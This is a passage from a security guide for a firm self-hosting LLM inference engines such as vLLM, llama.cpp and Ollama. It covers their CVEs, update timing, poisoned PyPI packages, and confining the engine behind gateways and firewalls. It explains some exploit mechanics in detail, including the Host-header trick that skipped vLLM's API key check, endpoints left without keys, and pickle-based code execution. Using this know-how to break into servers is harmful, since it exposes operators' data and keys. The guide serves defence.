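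The project does a lot of automated testing. Its full suite has 266 jobs, and in June the test machines ran for 13 million minutes, about 113 machine-hours per merged change. For each change, a script picks which jobs to run from a hand-maintained list, which Luu admits goes out of date quickly. The full suite runs every night and on every release candidate.

This testing mostly checks whether vLLM works. A release has to pass the full suite, a speed test and an accuracy test on mathematics, reasoning and tool calls. Luu describes no dedicated security test, and Codeego found no automated security scanning in the project's test configuration. A release could pass all three checks and still have a fault that, under rare timing, gives one user another user's cached text.

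Continuous fuzzing would help with part of this. Google's free OSS-Fuzz service continuously tests open-source programs such as OpenSSL and nginx with generated inputs, and a similar system tests the Linux kernel. These systems are good at finding inputs that crash a parser, but they are much less likely to find the faults GRIEF tests for, in which one user's request affects another's.

An outside audit goes deeper, but it covers only one version. If an audit of vLLM took two months and developers kept merging changes at June's pace, they would merge about 3,800 before the report arrived. Some parts, such as the API key check, presumably change slowly enough for an audit to stay useful. A project that releases every six months and maintains some versions for five years gets more lasting value from an audit for the same money.

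Rapid development is still better than none. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) surveyed 200 inference engines, including commercial platforms and services that forward requests, and found that 44 had no changes to their main code in six months. Of these, 43 were among the 121 that people run on their own machines, so more than a third of the engines a firm could install may have nobody to fix them.

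### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL, one of the older programs, earned its good entries in the table fairly recently. In April 2014, when a large share of the world's encrypted websites depended on OpenSSL, researchers disclosed a flaw in it that they called Heartbleed.

The flaw was in the heartbeat, a minor feature that lets one computer check whether the other is still there. The client sends a short message and states its length, and the server sends the same message back. OpenSSL copied as many bytes as the client had stated without checking how many had arrived. A client could send one byte, state a length of 65,535 and receive nearly 64 KB of whatever lay next to that byte in the server's memory. That memory might include passwords or the private key that proved the website's identity. Bleeding Llama comes from the same mistake, with a model file in place of a message,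 which is evidently why Cyera chose the name.

A contributor submitted the heartbeat code in 2011, and a member of OpenSSL's team reviewed and accepted it. It reached users in March 2012, and for the next two years anyone could read it and companies with large security teams used it every day. Steve Marquess, who managed the project's finances, wrote after the disclosure that OpenSSL typically received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one person working on it full time.

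Soon afterwards, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others set up a fund through the Linux Foundation, which paid for full-time developers and an audit. The OpenSSL project tightened its review rules and published a policy for handling vulnerabilities. Better tools also became standard. In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck showed that a fuzzer combined with a memory checker could find Heartbleed within hours, so the flaw hadn't been especially well hidden.

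vLLM isn't in the position OpenSSL was in. It has many committers, companies that pay some of them, and a large donated fleet of test machines. llama.cpp looks more similar, with its volunteers and the many products that contain it. But Heartbleed is a warning for both engines, because it shows that popularity and public code don't by themselves make anyone read a particular function. It would be a mistake to treat GitHub stars as a sign of security for the same reason.

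### What a CVE total measures

OpenSSL's developers published only a few vulnerabilities in 2013 but more than twenty in 2014, and the number stayed high for the next two years. It rose because more people were looking at the code, not because the code had suddenly become worse. Someone who compared CVE totals would have judged OpenSSL safest just before Heartbleed was disclosed and most dangerous while its developers were repairing it.

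Something similar may be happening to vLLM. It has received at least 15 CVE numbers since August 2025, including the disputed one and the probable duplicate. The increase probably reflects both new features and new attention, but we can't tell from the total how much each contributed.

Projects also differ in which bugs they count as vulnerabilities. vLLM's developers publish advisories for denial-of-service bugs, which llama.cpp's policy excludes. The Linux kernel's developers began assigning their own CVE numbers in 2024 and give one to almost any fix that might affect security, which adds up to thousands a year. KVM, which is part of the kernel, would look much worse than llama.cpp to an administrator who compared only the number of reported vulnerabilities.

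An administrator can learn more from individual CVEs than from the total by checking how long each flaw was in the code before anyone reported it and whether an attacker needed an account. The eval() flaw in vLLM lasted less than two months. The GPU overflow that could mix up users' results affected all versions before 0.27.0, so years of testing and use had not revealed it.

### 929 bugs in five engines

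Most bugs never get a CVE. Liu and colleagues, who ranked the engines by popularity, also ran what they call the first empirical study of engine bugs of all kinds. They studied llama.cpp, vLLM, TensorRT-LLM, Microsoft's DeepSpeed and Carnegie Mellon's MLC-LLM. For each engine, they collected GitHub issues that the developers had labeled as bugs and closed by 1 December 2024. They then took a random sample of each engine's issues and removed reports that were too vague or that turned out to be questions or cases of misuse.

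That left 929 bugs. Two of the researchers sorted the first half together to develop their categories, then classified the second half independently. Their agreement was 0.927 for symptoms and 0.873 for causes on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The whole analysis took more than 500 hours. Liu and colleagues found six symptoms, and they counted a few bugs under more than one:

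| Symptom | All stages | While running a model |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 603 | 363 |
| Unexpected output | 122 | 121 |
| A feature fails | 107 | 93 |
| Abnormal speed or memory use | 53 | 53 |
| Hang | 35 | 30 |
| Silent error | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 932 | 664 |

The other stages are installing the engine and converting a model, where a crash is annoying but harms no users. Once a model was running, 18% of the symptoms were unexpected output, such as garbled characters, incoherent text, endless repetition, and answers that varied even with randomness turned off.

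The researchers sorted the causes into 28 types. Faulty functions, such as a wrong formula in a GPU routine, accounted for 41% of cases. Another 29% came from the environment (the hardware, drivers and libraries around the engine) and 23% from configuration. Older infrastructure has less trouble of this kind. KVM has to work with a handful of processor families, whereas Luu says vLLM supports more than 600 types of accelerator, and a change that works on one Nvidia GPU may fail on an AMD one. This is a reason to expect engines to stay bug-prone even with excellent reviewers.

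The firm can't use the study to estimate how likely a leak is, because the study relies on reports, and people mostly report failures they notice, such as crashes. The 12 silent errors are therefore a minimum, since a mixed-up answer that reads well would probably never be reported. Only 37 cases involved the management of memory and other resources, including 11 in caches and 4 in releasing resources wrongly. Security flaws are most likely in these areas, but their small share of reports doesn't show that such faults are rare.

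The percentages also describe the average engine bug only approximately. The researchers sampled about two-thirds of llama.cpp's labeled reports and a quarter of vLLM's, then combined the results without weighting, so a llama.cpp bug was almost three times as likely as a vLLM bug to be included.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that the engines have much in common, because the correlations between their symptoms were all above 0.9. This is weak evidence, because if crashes are by far the most common symptom in every engine, the six categories will correlate strongly even if the engines differ in everything else. The causes correlated less closely, though still above 0.5, and the engines differed in where bugs occurred. The code that loads models had the most bugs in vLLM (21%), while the tools that convert models had the most in llama.cpp (18%). The llama.cpp figure is another reason to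 test a converted file before giving it to staff.

### 529 vulnerabilities and 63,243 public services

In *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied only security flaws, but across a much wider range of software, from databases to chat interfaces. They searched CVE records, GitHub's advisories, huntr and the publications of four security companies. After removing duplicates, unrelated entries and flaws from before ChatGPT's release, they classified the remaining 529 vulnerabilities, found in 77 projects, by hand.

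Most of the 529 flaws were of kinds already known in other software. Only 98 of them (18.5%) had to do with language models, for example through a model file or a prompt template. The largest group of ordinary flaws was path traversal, in which an attacker uses a file name such as "../../passwords" to reach files outside the permitted folder. Web servers had this problem in the 1990s. Because the rules that would have prevented most of these flaws have existed for decades, comparing inference engines with nginx is fairer than it may seem.

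In the survey, nine serving software projects had a total of 21 vulnerabilities, an average of 2.3 each, while chat interfaces and similar applications averaged 10. But 348 of the 529 records came from huntr, which pays people for reports, so the totals depend heavily on where bounty hunters chose to look.

The researchers then estimated how many public servers had flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. They took 233 such flaws in 21 projects and used FOFA, a search engine for machines on the internet, to find servers running those projects. Of 353,211 addresses, 63,243 responded. The researchers compared each one's version number with the versions listed in the advisories. By this estimate, 28,870 of the services that responded, or 45.6%, had at least one of the flaws.

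That percentage needs care, because three projects supply 91.6% of the affected services:

| Project | Services that answered | Affected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 8,103 | 5,534 | 68% |
| Open WebUI, a chat interface | 15,873 | 12,097 | 76% |
| Dify, a tool for building applications | 16,077 | 8,809 | 55% |
| The other 18 projects | 23,190 | 2,430 | 10% |

Wang and colleagues list eight projects individually, but vLLM and llama.cpp are not among them, so the 45.6% can't be used as an estimate for either. Ollama's 68% is the closest figure because Ollama builds on llama.cpp, but it includes flaws in Ollama's own code.

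The researchers didn't attack anyone's server. They counted a service as affected if its version number appeared in an advisory, so the count may include services that had the vulnerable feature switched off or ran a patched copy under an old version number. The firm's server also differs from these because it should not be reachable from the internet. Still, all these flaws were already public, and if the estimate is roughly right, tens of thousands of operators had not acted on the advisories.

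### Who gains from public code

With an open-source engine, the firm can search the code for eval(), see who approved a change, and install a fix without waiting for a vendor. Outsiders can do the same, and they found most of the flaws in both engines. When a maintainer doesn't respond, someone else can publish a patch, as Cyera did for llama.cpp. *The Silent Hyperparameter* surveyed 51 commercial platforms, all of them proprietary, and none of this is possible with them. Their customers have to take the operator's word for how it separates tenants, and they don't know whether it runs vLLM itself.

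But attackers can read a fix as easily as users can. A change that adds a size check shows which size was unchecked, which makes anyone who hasn't updated easier to attack. Incomplete fixes are worse. Someone who read llama.cpp's July 2025 repair closely had a good chance of finding the second overflow, and the first person to find it may not have reported it.

Closed code wouldn't remove this problem. Attackers routinely compare the old and new versions of a compiled program to find what changed, although this takes more skill than reading a public fix. A vendor that runs the software itself has an advantage because it can update its own servers before it publishes anything. A firm that installs the engine itself is probably better off with public code, provided that somebody there installs fixes promptly. If nobody does, public code may help attackers more than it helps the firm.

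### AI-assisted bug finding in 2026

Language models have made it easier to look for flaws in any code. In January 2026, OpenSSL's developers published twelve vulnerabilities at once, and the security company AISLE reported that its AI system had found all of them. By then OpenSSL had been through more than a decade of audits, fuzzing and paid work. If an AI system could still find a dozen flaws in it, the inference engines very likely contain more.

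That same month, however, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the download tool curl, announced that his project would stop paying for vulnerability reports because language models had produced so many worthless ones. The complaint on oss-security about a deluge of reports had the same cause.

These two experiences are compatible. Suppose a maintainer needs two hours to check a report. If one report in ten describes a real flaw, finding each real flaw takes 20 hours of checking. If nine in ten do, it takes a little over two hours, but the same number of reports leaves the maintainer with nine times as many flaws to repair, and each repair needs review and testing. Better AI tools could therefore solve curl's problem and still overwhelm a small team. OpenSSL has paid staff to handle a dozen findings, whereas llama.cpp depends on volunteers.

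vLLM's developers also use AI on their own side. Every night a bot runs the full test suite, reads the logs of new failures and searches the latest changes for the cause. It then prepares a change that would undo the faulty one, about 1.5 times a day. According to Luu, it identifies the right failure and the right cause around 70% of the time. A person still has to check every proposal, and nearly a third of them are wrong, but starting from a mostly reliable guess is faster than starting from a log file. The bot only investigates failures that a test has already detected, so it does nothing for flaws that no test looks for.

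Attackers can use similar tools without having to check reports, write repairs or wait 90 days. An AI system that compares two versions of an engine and explains which flaw was fixed would shorten the time between a release and the first attacks. Engineers at Amazon and Red Hat can respond by working faster. A firm with one administrator can mainly limit how many people can reach the engine and make sure that installing a fix takes hours rather than weeks.

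## Choosing a version and deciding when to update

vLLM usually releases fixes together with other changes, so an administrator who installs every fix within hours will often be among the first people to run those changes. Version 0.11.1, which contained the first fix for the prompt-embedding flaw, also included 1,456 changes from 449 contributors, 184 of them new to the project, according to NewReleases' *github vllm-project/vllm v0.11.1*, a copy of the release notes. A release of that size almost certainly contains new faults. After releasing 0.20.0 in spring 2026, vLLM's developers had to publish two emergency patches within days. Luu explains that one popular model had stopped working when split across several of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and another had become much slower.

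An administrator who waits avoids such surprises, but keeps holes that attackers can read about.

### Five flaws and four versions

The table shows which of five vLLM flaws from the earlier sections the firm would have if it chose each of four versions. The last column estimates how long each flaw was in released code before its first fix.

| Flaw | Affected versions | 0.10.0 (July 2025) | 0.14.1 (January 2026) | 0.18.0 (March 2026) | 0.22.0 (May 2026) | Time in releases |
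|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video and image chain, CVE-2026-22778 | 0.8.3 to before 0.14.1 | Yes | No | No | No | Almost ten months |
| eval() in a tool parser, CVE-2025-9141 | 0.10.0 to before 0.10.1.1 | Yes | No | No | No | About four weeks |
| Prompt embeddings, CVE-2025-62164 | 0.10.2 to before 0.11.1 | No | No | No | Open again, under another number | About nine weeks |
| Hardcoded trust_remote_code, CVE-2026-27893 | 0.10.1 to before 0.18.0 | No | Yes | No | No | About seven months |
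| assert check, CVE-2026-41523 | Before 0.22.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown |

A "yes" means that the code contains the flaw, but an attacker may not be able to exploit it. The assert flaw is exploitable only when Python runs in optimised mode, and the eval() flaw only with one particular parser. The video chain would probably have worried this firm most, because the firm's vision model may accept video.

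The steady improvement across versions in the table depends on which versions it includes. Suppose the firm had started on 0.10.0, with three of the flaws, and updated promptly. Version 0.10.1 introduced the hardcoded trust_remote_code and 0.10.1.1 removed the eval() flaw, so the firm would still have had three. Version 0.10.2, which moved to PyTorch 2.8.0, introduced the prompt-embedding flaw, so by September 2025 the firm would have had four, more than a firm that had not updated since July.

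Updating would still have been right. By then the eval() flaw was public, along with a description of how to exploit it, while the other four were apparently unknown outside the project. A published flaw is much more dangerous than an undiscovered one, and a simple count of flaws doesn't reflect that difference.

Version 0.22.0 has none of the five flaws in their original form, but the prompt-embedding vulnerability had returned by then. The fault with two simultaneous loads was fixed only in 0.26.0, and the GPU overflow that can mix up users' results only in 0.27.0. vLLM's home page, *The High-Throughput and Memory-Efficient inference and serving engine for LLMs*, lists 0.34.0 as the latest release. It includes all these fixes, but also 1,061 other changes, and nobody yet knows what flaws they contain.

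### What a waiting period catches

The ages in the table are approximate. The eval() flaw was in released code for at most 43 days. SourceForge (2025), which mirrors software releases, has files for 0.9.2, the version before 0.10.0, dated 6 to 8 July 2025, and the fix came out on 20 August. The nine weeks given for prompt embeddings is the time to the first fix. GitLab considers that fix insufficient and lists versions before 0.13.0 as affected, which makes the age about three months. The assert flaw has no age because NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) doesn't give the version that introduced it.

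A waiting period protects the firm from a new flaw only if somebody finds it before the period ends. If the firm had waited four weeks before installing each release, it might just have avoided the eval() flaw. Even with a two-month wait, it would have installed the other three flaws whose ages are known. Waiting long enough to avoid the video chain would have meant running code that was almost ten months old, with every hole found in the meantime.

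Waiting to update works much better against plainly broken releases, because users notice those quickly. In some models, vLLM 0.25.0 could corrupt intermediate results and produce rows of exclamation marks. An administrator who waited before installing it would already have had access to the fix described in NewReleases' *pypi vllm 0.25.1*.

Sometimes a release fixes a security flaw but makes answers less accurate. Version 0.18.0 of vLLM fixed the hardcoded trust_remote_code, but NewReleases' *vLLM v0.18.0* lists a known loss of accuracy for Qwen3.5 models with a compressed KV cache on Nvidia's B200 GPUs. A firm with that combination had to choose between security and accuracy, at least for a while. It could have stayed on the older version safely if it loaded only models it trusted, because exploiting the flaw requires a malicious model. It could also have updated and switched off cache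 compression, which would have used more memory.

### Always the newest version

vLLM's developers aim for a release every two weeks, so this policy means about 26 updates a year. If each one takes a working day, including the time to read the results of the overnight tests, it takes up roughly a tenth of one person's job. Patches come on top. releasealert.dev's *vllm-project/vllm* counted 167 releases by June 2026, on average one every seven days.

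In return, the firm gets fixes before the flaws are announced. SourceForge (2026) dates the files for 0.22.0 to 29 May, but NVD received the description of the assert flaw on 22 June. For those 24 days, anyone who compared the two versions could find the fix, but an administrator who updated only in response to advisories had no reason to install it.

Many fixes never get a CVE number. The security notes for one later release, in NewReleases' *v0.29.0*, include a limit of 1,024 on the length of cache_salt, the field that keeps departments' caches apart, because a very long value could tie up the scheduler. They also include a change that stops vLLM from writing API keys to its startup logs. Anyone who updates for that reason should also replace the old keys, since the old logs still contain them. The notes list a fix for a bug that let repeated image requests terminate the engine, but under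 a different heading. For 400 people who share a vision model, that is a security fix, and an administrator who read only the security heading would have missed it.

The same release changed several defaults. One change gave every server the same starting value for its cache hashes, which helps operators who share a cache between servers but also lets an attacker calculate hashes in advance. This could make collisions easier to prepare if the hash function is weak, though it should be of little use against SHA-256. Because an update can change defaults in this way, an administrator needs to repeat the configuration tests afterwards, even if nobody at the firm has changed a setting.

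### A fixed delay with exceptions

Under this policy, the firm waits two weeks after a release, then installs it with any patches published by then. The firm would have skipped the original 0.20.0 and installed 0.22.0 by 12 June, ten days before the assert flaw became public.

The exceptions are fixes for flaws that clients can reach in the firm's own configuration, or that could let one user's data reach another user. For these, the administrator switches off the affected feature the same day if possible, tests the new version overnight and installs it the next morning. All five flaws in the table had a stopgap. The firm could refuse video, change the tool parser, leave prompt embeddings off, stop loading unfamiliar models or start Python in its normal mode. The GPU overflow had no obvious stopgap, so the administrator would have had to install the fix at once or give departments separate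 servers.

vLLM doesn't seem to maintain older versions for long, so a fix usually comes in a new release, and the exception ends the waiting period for everything else in that release. Regular updates keep this jump small. Between 0.10.0 and 0.11.1, three releases alone brought 2,923 changes. Apache Beam, a data-processing project, shows how far a version can fall behind. An automated tool proposed that its developers move from vLLM 0.10.1.1 to 0.20.0 in one step, about eight months after the older version came out. If something breaks after a jump like that, thousands of changes could be responsible.

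A firm that can't manage 26 updates a year can take every second release. It would then need 13 planned updates a year plus the exceptions, and its version would be between two and six weeks old. It should keep the previous version ready to restore. But if the update fixed a serious vulnerability, going back reintroduces it, so the administrator should restore the stopgap as well.

### A distributor's build

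Red Hat sells vLLM as a set of container images, which package a program with the libraries it needs. According to the *Release notes* for its inference server, Red Hat publishes security updates separately from the product's main releases. A customer can therefore get a security fix without first moving to a new version.

A slower schedule can help avoid short-lived flaws such as the eval() flaw, which lasted four weeks upstream. Red Hat says the flaw "never affected any Red Hat products". The company doesn't explain why, but a flaw that brief can easily be introduced and fixed between two product releases.

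The same slowness can leave customers exposed. The video chain did affect Red Hat, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates it critical because an attacker needs neither an account nor any action by a user. Even so, some of the company's advisories for it came months after vLLM's fix. For the hardcoded trust_remote_code, GitLab's *CVE-2026-27893* (2026) lists at least five Red Hat advisories, two with numbers around 10,140 and three around 19,700. Red Hat numbers its advisories in order through the year, so some products probably got the fix long after others.

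Other distributors have lagged too. Intel dates its vLLM 0.21.0 image, which it describes as actively maintained, to 26 June 2026, four weeks after version 0.22.0 came out. Unless Intel added the fixes itself, the image had the assert flaw and the flaw in the API key check. In October, Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a catalogue of software packages, still listed 0.15.1 as the latest version in the main package collection for the Linux distribution NixOS, although its data may have been out of date. Debian's *CVE-2026-41523* records only an intention to package vLLM, so Debian users have to get it elsewhere.

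None of these records mentions a break-in that resulted from the delay. The harm they show is extra weeks or months of exposure.

For this firm, the fixed delay with exceptions is probably best, provided that the administrator reads the release notes every two weeks. If nobody will, a distributor's build is safer than an engine that nobody updates. Before signing with a distributor, the firm should ask which version of vLLM the product contains and when the product received each of the last five critical fixes, because "supported" can mean a repair within days or in the next quarterly release.

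### The packages underneath

The vLLM version number doesn't determine which code runs, because vLLM installs many other packages. One of them, PyTorch, has caused two different kinds of problems.

In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed CVE-2025-32434. In versions up to 2.5.1, a hostile pickle file could run code even in PyTorch's restricted loading mode, weights_only=True. Many programs, including vLLM, had adopted this mode to fix unsafe loading, so the flaw exposed them even though their own code hadn't changed. PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed the flaw, and vLLM had already adopted that version in its 0.8.0 release in March. Operators of older vLLM versions couldn't update PyTorch alone, because each vLLM release contains code compiled for one PyTorch version. They had to update both or refuse pickle files.

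The prompt-embedding flaw, by contrast, came with a newer version, PyTorch 2.8.0, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025). An administrator therefore can't avoid both problems by always choosing the newer or the older version of a package.

Attackers can also replace a package instead of looking for a bug in it. Most Python programmers install packages from PyPI, a public index that anyone can upload to. In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds (automatic daily versions for testing) depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own index. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and the installer, pip, chose that one instead. Between 25 and 30 December, people who installed the nightly build on Linux with pip got a program that collected environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from their home directories. The stable releases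 were unaffected.

In March 2026, attackers uploaded two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI under the project's real name. LiteLLM is a gateway that forwards requests to many model providers, and some firms put it in front of vLLM. A gateway holds the keys to every service behind it, which makes it an attractive target. The attackers had apparently stolen the upload credentials through a compromised security scanner in LiteLLM's build process. Their code searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys and other secrets, and in 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. PyPI removed both versions within hours.

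A two-week wait would have kept both packages off the firm's server. The case for waiting is much stronger with hostile packages than with ordinary vulnerabilities, because users tend to notice a hostile package within days when thousands of them install it. uv, the installer that vLLM's developers recommend, can ignore packages uploaded after a chosen date, which extends the wait to the engine's dependencies.

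vLLM has had a smaller scare of its own. NewReleases' *pypi vllm 0.22.1* reports that the developers stopped installing a FlashInfer package in their container build while PyPI had it in quarantine. FlashInfer supplies fast GPU routines. The reason for the quarantine is unclear, and it may have been a false alarm. But the build had fetched the package through an option that adds a second index beside PyPI, the same arrangement that made the torchtriton attack possible. The installation command for Intel GPUs in 0.29.0 adds two further indexes and tells uv to accept the best match from any of them. uv's developers named that setting "unsafe-best-match". The firm has Nvidia GPUs and doesn't need it.

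### Controlling what gets installed

Luu describes how an unpinned dependency can confuse even vLLM's developers. A test passed on Monday and crashed on Wednesday. No relevant vLLM code had changed, but the build had picked up a new version of FlashInfer. The developers now keep a lock file, which lists an exact version for every package, including those that other packages need. They update it from time to time and run all their tests with the new versions.

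That file governs the developers' tests but not a customer's installation, so a customer who runs the usual installation command may get a newer combination that nobody has tested. The official container image is closer to the tested combination because the developers build both from the same base. The firm should therefore use the image and identify it by its hash, since whoever controls the account can move a tag such as "v0.29.0" to a different image.

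As with model files, pinning a package's hash protects only against substitutions made after the hash was recorded. It would have blocked the malicious torchtriton for anyone who had pinned the genuine package. But pinning also keeps old vulnerabilities in place until somebody changes the pin.

A software inventory, often called an SBOM, lists every package and version inside an image. It doesn't block anything, but when news of a compromised package arrives, the administrator can use it to find out in minutes whether the firm has that package. The inventory must also list software bundled inside other packages. If it had listed OpenCV but not the copy of FFmpeg within it, an administrator checking for the video flaw would have wrongly concluded that the image was unaffected.

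A signed release or provenance record can help show who built a file and from which source code. A hash shows only that a download matches what somebody uploaded. PyPI can publish a signed record that connects a file to the project's public build process. For vLLM 0.29.0, it provides hashes but no such record, and it states that it is not a package auditing service. Someone who stole the upload credentials could therefore publish a file containing code that was never on GitHub, and the download would still match its hash.

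In *What happened to 0.23.0 release?*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user noticed that 0.23.0 was on PyPI but its GitHub announcement had disappeared, and worried because of recent attacks on popular packages. A reply explained that the developers sometimes hide announcements until a release is ready. This was probably true, but the user had to take it on trust because there was no provenance record to check the file against.

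vLLM's developers do protect part of the build. Compiling the GPU code takes a long time, so they store the results and reuse them. All builder machines can read this store, but only those that build the main branch can write to it. Otherwise, someone could submit a harmless-looking change for testing and leave altered machine code for the next release to pick up. A signature wouldn't reveal such an attack, because the project's own machines would have produced the file.

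A private mirror is the firm's own store of approved packages and images. If the server can install only from there, a stranger's upload to PyPI can't reach it, and neither can an unplanned update. The mirror also makes the two-week wait automatic. For one server, a registry with the current and previous images can be enough. But a mirror doesn't inspect what the administrator adds, and if nobody adds new versions, the server will fall behind on updates, as it would with a slow distributor.

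### Updates on the laptops

llama.cpp's developers often publish several builds a day, so its newest version may be only a few hours old. The administrator can choose a build from two weeks earlier, check whether any later change repairs a serious flaw in it, and test it with the firm's approved models. One such choice a month is probably enough, with the same exceptions as for the server.

Employees who have installed Ollama may prefer its automatic updater, which would have brought them the fix for Bleeding Llama without any effort. But an updater downloads and runs a program, so it needs to check the download at least as carefully as a person would. In 2026, researchers published two flaws in Ollama's Windows updater, and NewMaxx's post on Bleeding Llama also covered them. The updater reportedly didn't verify the downloaded program's signature, and it used text from the server's reply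 to decide where to save the file. Someone who controlled that reply could have put their own program in the folder Windows uses to start programs at login. They would first have had to take over the update server or redirect the connection, which is hard as long as the connection is encrypted.

Switching the updater off closes this route but leaves the laptop on its current version, which may predate the Bleeding Llama fix. The administrator should therefore switch it off only where the firm can deliver new versions itself. The shared folder with the approved models is a convenient place for them if the firm's device management can also install them, since employees who have to install them by hand will forget.

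## Confining the engine so that a compromise stays small

Updates fix only known flaws, so even an administrator who installed every update immediately would have run vLLM with the GPU overflow until someone discovered it. It is safer to assume that an attacker will one day run code inside the engine, and to decide in advance what they could reach.

### A gateway in front of the API

vLLM's API key protects less than an operator might expect. According to vLLM's security documentation as of October 2026, the server checks the key only on addresses that begin with /v1, /v2, /inference or /cohere. Many others on the same port need no key:

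- /invocations, /generative_scoring, /pooling, /classify, /score and /rerank run the model.
- /pause stops the server from generating answers, /abort_requests throws away work in progress, and /update_weights can change the model itself.
- If the operator has set VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE=1, /collective_rpc lets a caller run arbitrary internal functions of the engine.

Chaudary (2026) tested API key checking in vLLM 0.33.0 on 9 November and reported the results in *Self-Hosted LLM for Sensitive Data*. A request to /invocations succeeded without a key, while the same request to /v1/chat/completions was rejected as unauthorized. This is one person's test on a personal blog, but it agrees with what the developers write. Chaudary also found that /metrics was open, although it is missing from the developers' list of unprotected endpoints.

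The usual remedy is a gateway, a separate server that receives all requests and passes on only those it recognizes. The administrator should list the permitted addresses rather than the forbidden ones, because the forbidden ones change. According to an older edition of the vLLM documentation, /inference/v1/generate still accepted requests without a key. The firm's chat program probably needs only /v1/chat/completions. When Chaudary put such a list into nginx, the two open addresses returned "not found".

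A gateway can also help when the key check itself fails, as it did in CVE-2026-48746, the bypass that version 0.22.0 fixed. vLLM uses Starlette, a Python library for web services. Each HTTP request contains a path, such as /v1/chat/completions, and a Host header with the server's name. Starlette joined the two into one web address and then split it again to find the path. In a web address, everything after a question mark counts as parameters. A client who gave the host as "foo?" therefore produced

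http://foo?/v1/chat/completions,

which has an empty path. The key check found no /v1 and let the request through. The part of Starlette that chooses which function to run used the original path, so the model answered.

OSV gives this flaw a severity score of 9.1. According to CIRCL's copy of the advisory, servers behind nginx were safe because nginx rejects such a Host header. *BADHOST* (2026), from OSTIF, an organization that arranges security audits, says an expert at X41 D-Sec found the flaw by hand during an audit of vLLM. It also cautions that gateways accepting HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's protocol, need their own test, and that updating Starlette on the host doesn't replace the old copy often included in container images.

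LiteLLM, the gateway whose packages attackers poisoned in March 2026, was among the programs with the Starlette fault, and it has had other flaws. *Off Guard* (Shriki and Cohen, 2026), written for the security company Wiz, describes a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM servers on the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or needed no key. The researchers also found a way past LiteLLM's login and a way for someone with access to run code as root. In October, the security company Check Point published two more flaws that let anyone with an account take over the gateway, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway*.

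LiteLLM is useful to a company that buys from many model providers. This firm has one model on one server, so nginx is enough and has a smaller attack surface. Employees log in to the chat program, and nginx accepts requests only from that program.

The chat program then has to keep the departments' cached data separate. It already sets the cache_salt, and it should also delete the uuid field from requests. A client can use this field to label an image, and vLLM then looks up cached results by the label instead of the image's contents. If two people use the label "invoice-1042" for different invoices, vLLM answers both from whichever arrived first. Without the field, vLLM hashes each image, which takes slightly longer but avoids the mix-up.

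### Traffic between nodes

A gateway protects only the port it stands in front of. vLLM can open a second port for gRPC, another way for programs to call each other. That port has no authentication or encryption, so anyone who reaches it can run the model or shut the engine down. It stays closed unless the operator sets --grpc-port, which the firm has no reason to do.

PyTorch's equally unprotected ports are harder to avoid. When several machines share a model, they exchange intermediate results through these ports, so someone on the same network could read prompts in transit or send the engine their own data. PyTorch's developers left out authorization for the sake of speed.

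Telling vLLM which network to use isn't enough to confine it, as CVE-2025-47277 shows. vLLM can send parts of the KV cache from one node to another, and the option --kv-ip is meant to restrict this traffic to one address. With a transfer method called PyNcclPipe, vLLM ignored the option and listened on every network the machine belonged to. The receiving side read incoming messages with pickle, so anyone who could connect could run commands.

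Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) rates the flaw as moderate because several conditions had to be met at once. The operator had to use vLLM's older V0 engine in a version from 0.6.5 to 0.8.4, turn on an experimental feature, connect the node to an untrusted network, and rely on --kv-ip for protection. Three parties reported the flaw independently, though, so it can't have been very hard to find. Red Hat's containers have a single network interface, so --kv-ip couldn't have separated traffic there. Red Hat instead restricts the traffic with network rules outside the engine.

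Those rules keep working when the engine has a bug. With one server, the engine needs only a firewall that blocks every incoming connection except the gateway's, and the administrator needs a separate route. If the firm buys a second server, it should connect the two through a switch that nothing else uses. This keeps other machines away from the traffic but doesn't encrypt it, so a firm that must encrypt data in transit also needs something like IPsec, which encrypts traffic below the level of the engine.

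### No outbound network

An engine sends its answers over connections that clients open. Once its model is in a local folder, it rarely needs to open connections of its own, so the firewall can block every connection the engine tries to open, including those to the firm's own services and to a cloud provider's metadata address.

With outbound connections blocked, a client can't use the engine to fetch pages from an internal service, a model's configuration can't load code from another repository, and an attacker who gets code to run can't have it connect out for instructions. The block should be in a firewall outside the server, because an attacker who takes over the whole machine could switch off a firewall running on it.

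Blocking the engine's outbound connections doesn't stop an attacker who has an account. If a sales employee takes over the engine, they can make it return stolen letters as the answer to their next question. An outside publisher who hid code in a model can't ask the engine questions, so they can't retrieve the letters.

The chat program can upload images with the request, so vLLM never has to fetch them. A firm that needs vLLM to fetch images from the web should set `--allowed-media-domains` to the sites it uses. It should also set `VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS` to 0, because a permitted site could otherwise redirect vLLM to a forbidden one. The administrator should also set `VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS=1`, which stops vLLM from sending usage statistics to its developers. After that, nearly any blocked connection in the firewall's log is worth investigating.

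### No credentials on the host

Attackers often break into a machine mainly for the keys stored on it. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that had security incidents between October and early November. In several cases the attackers looked for keys in environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. Wiz traced two stolen keys and found that somebody had tested each within 30 minutes. Four days later, one was used to make about 800,000 calls to Amazon's model service in 30 hours. The total usage on the two keys came to more than $100,000 at list prices.

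These were hosting platforms, and Wiz found no flaw common to all of them, so the cases don't show how often attackers break into self-hosted engines. But they do show that the firm would have to cancel a stolen key within half an hour, which is less time than most administrators would need to notice the theft.

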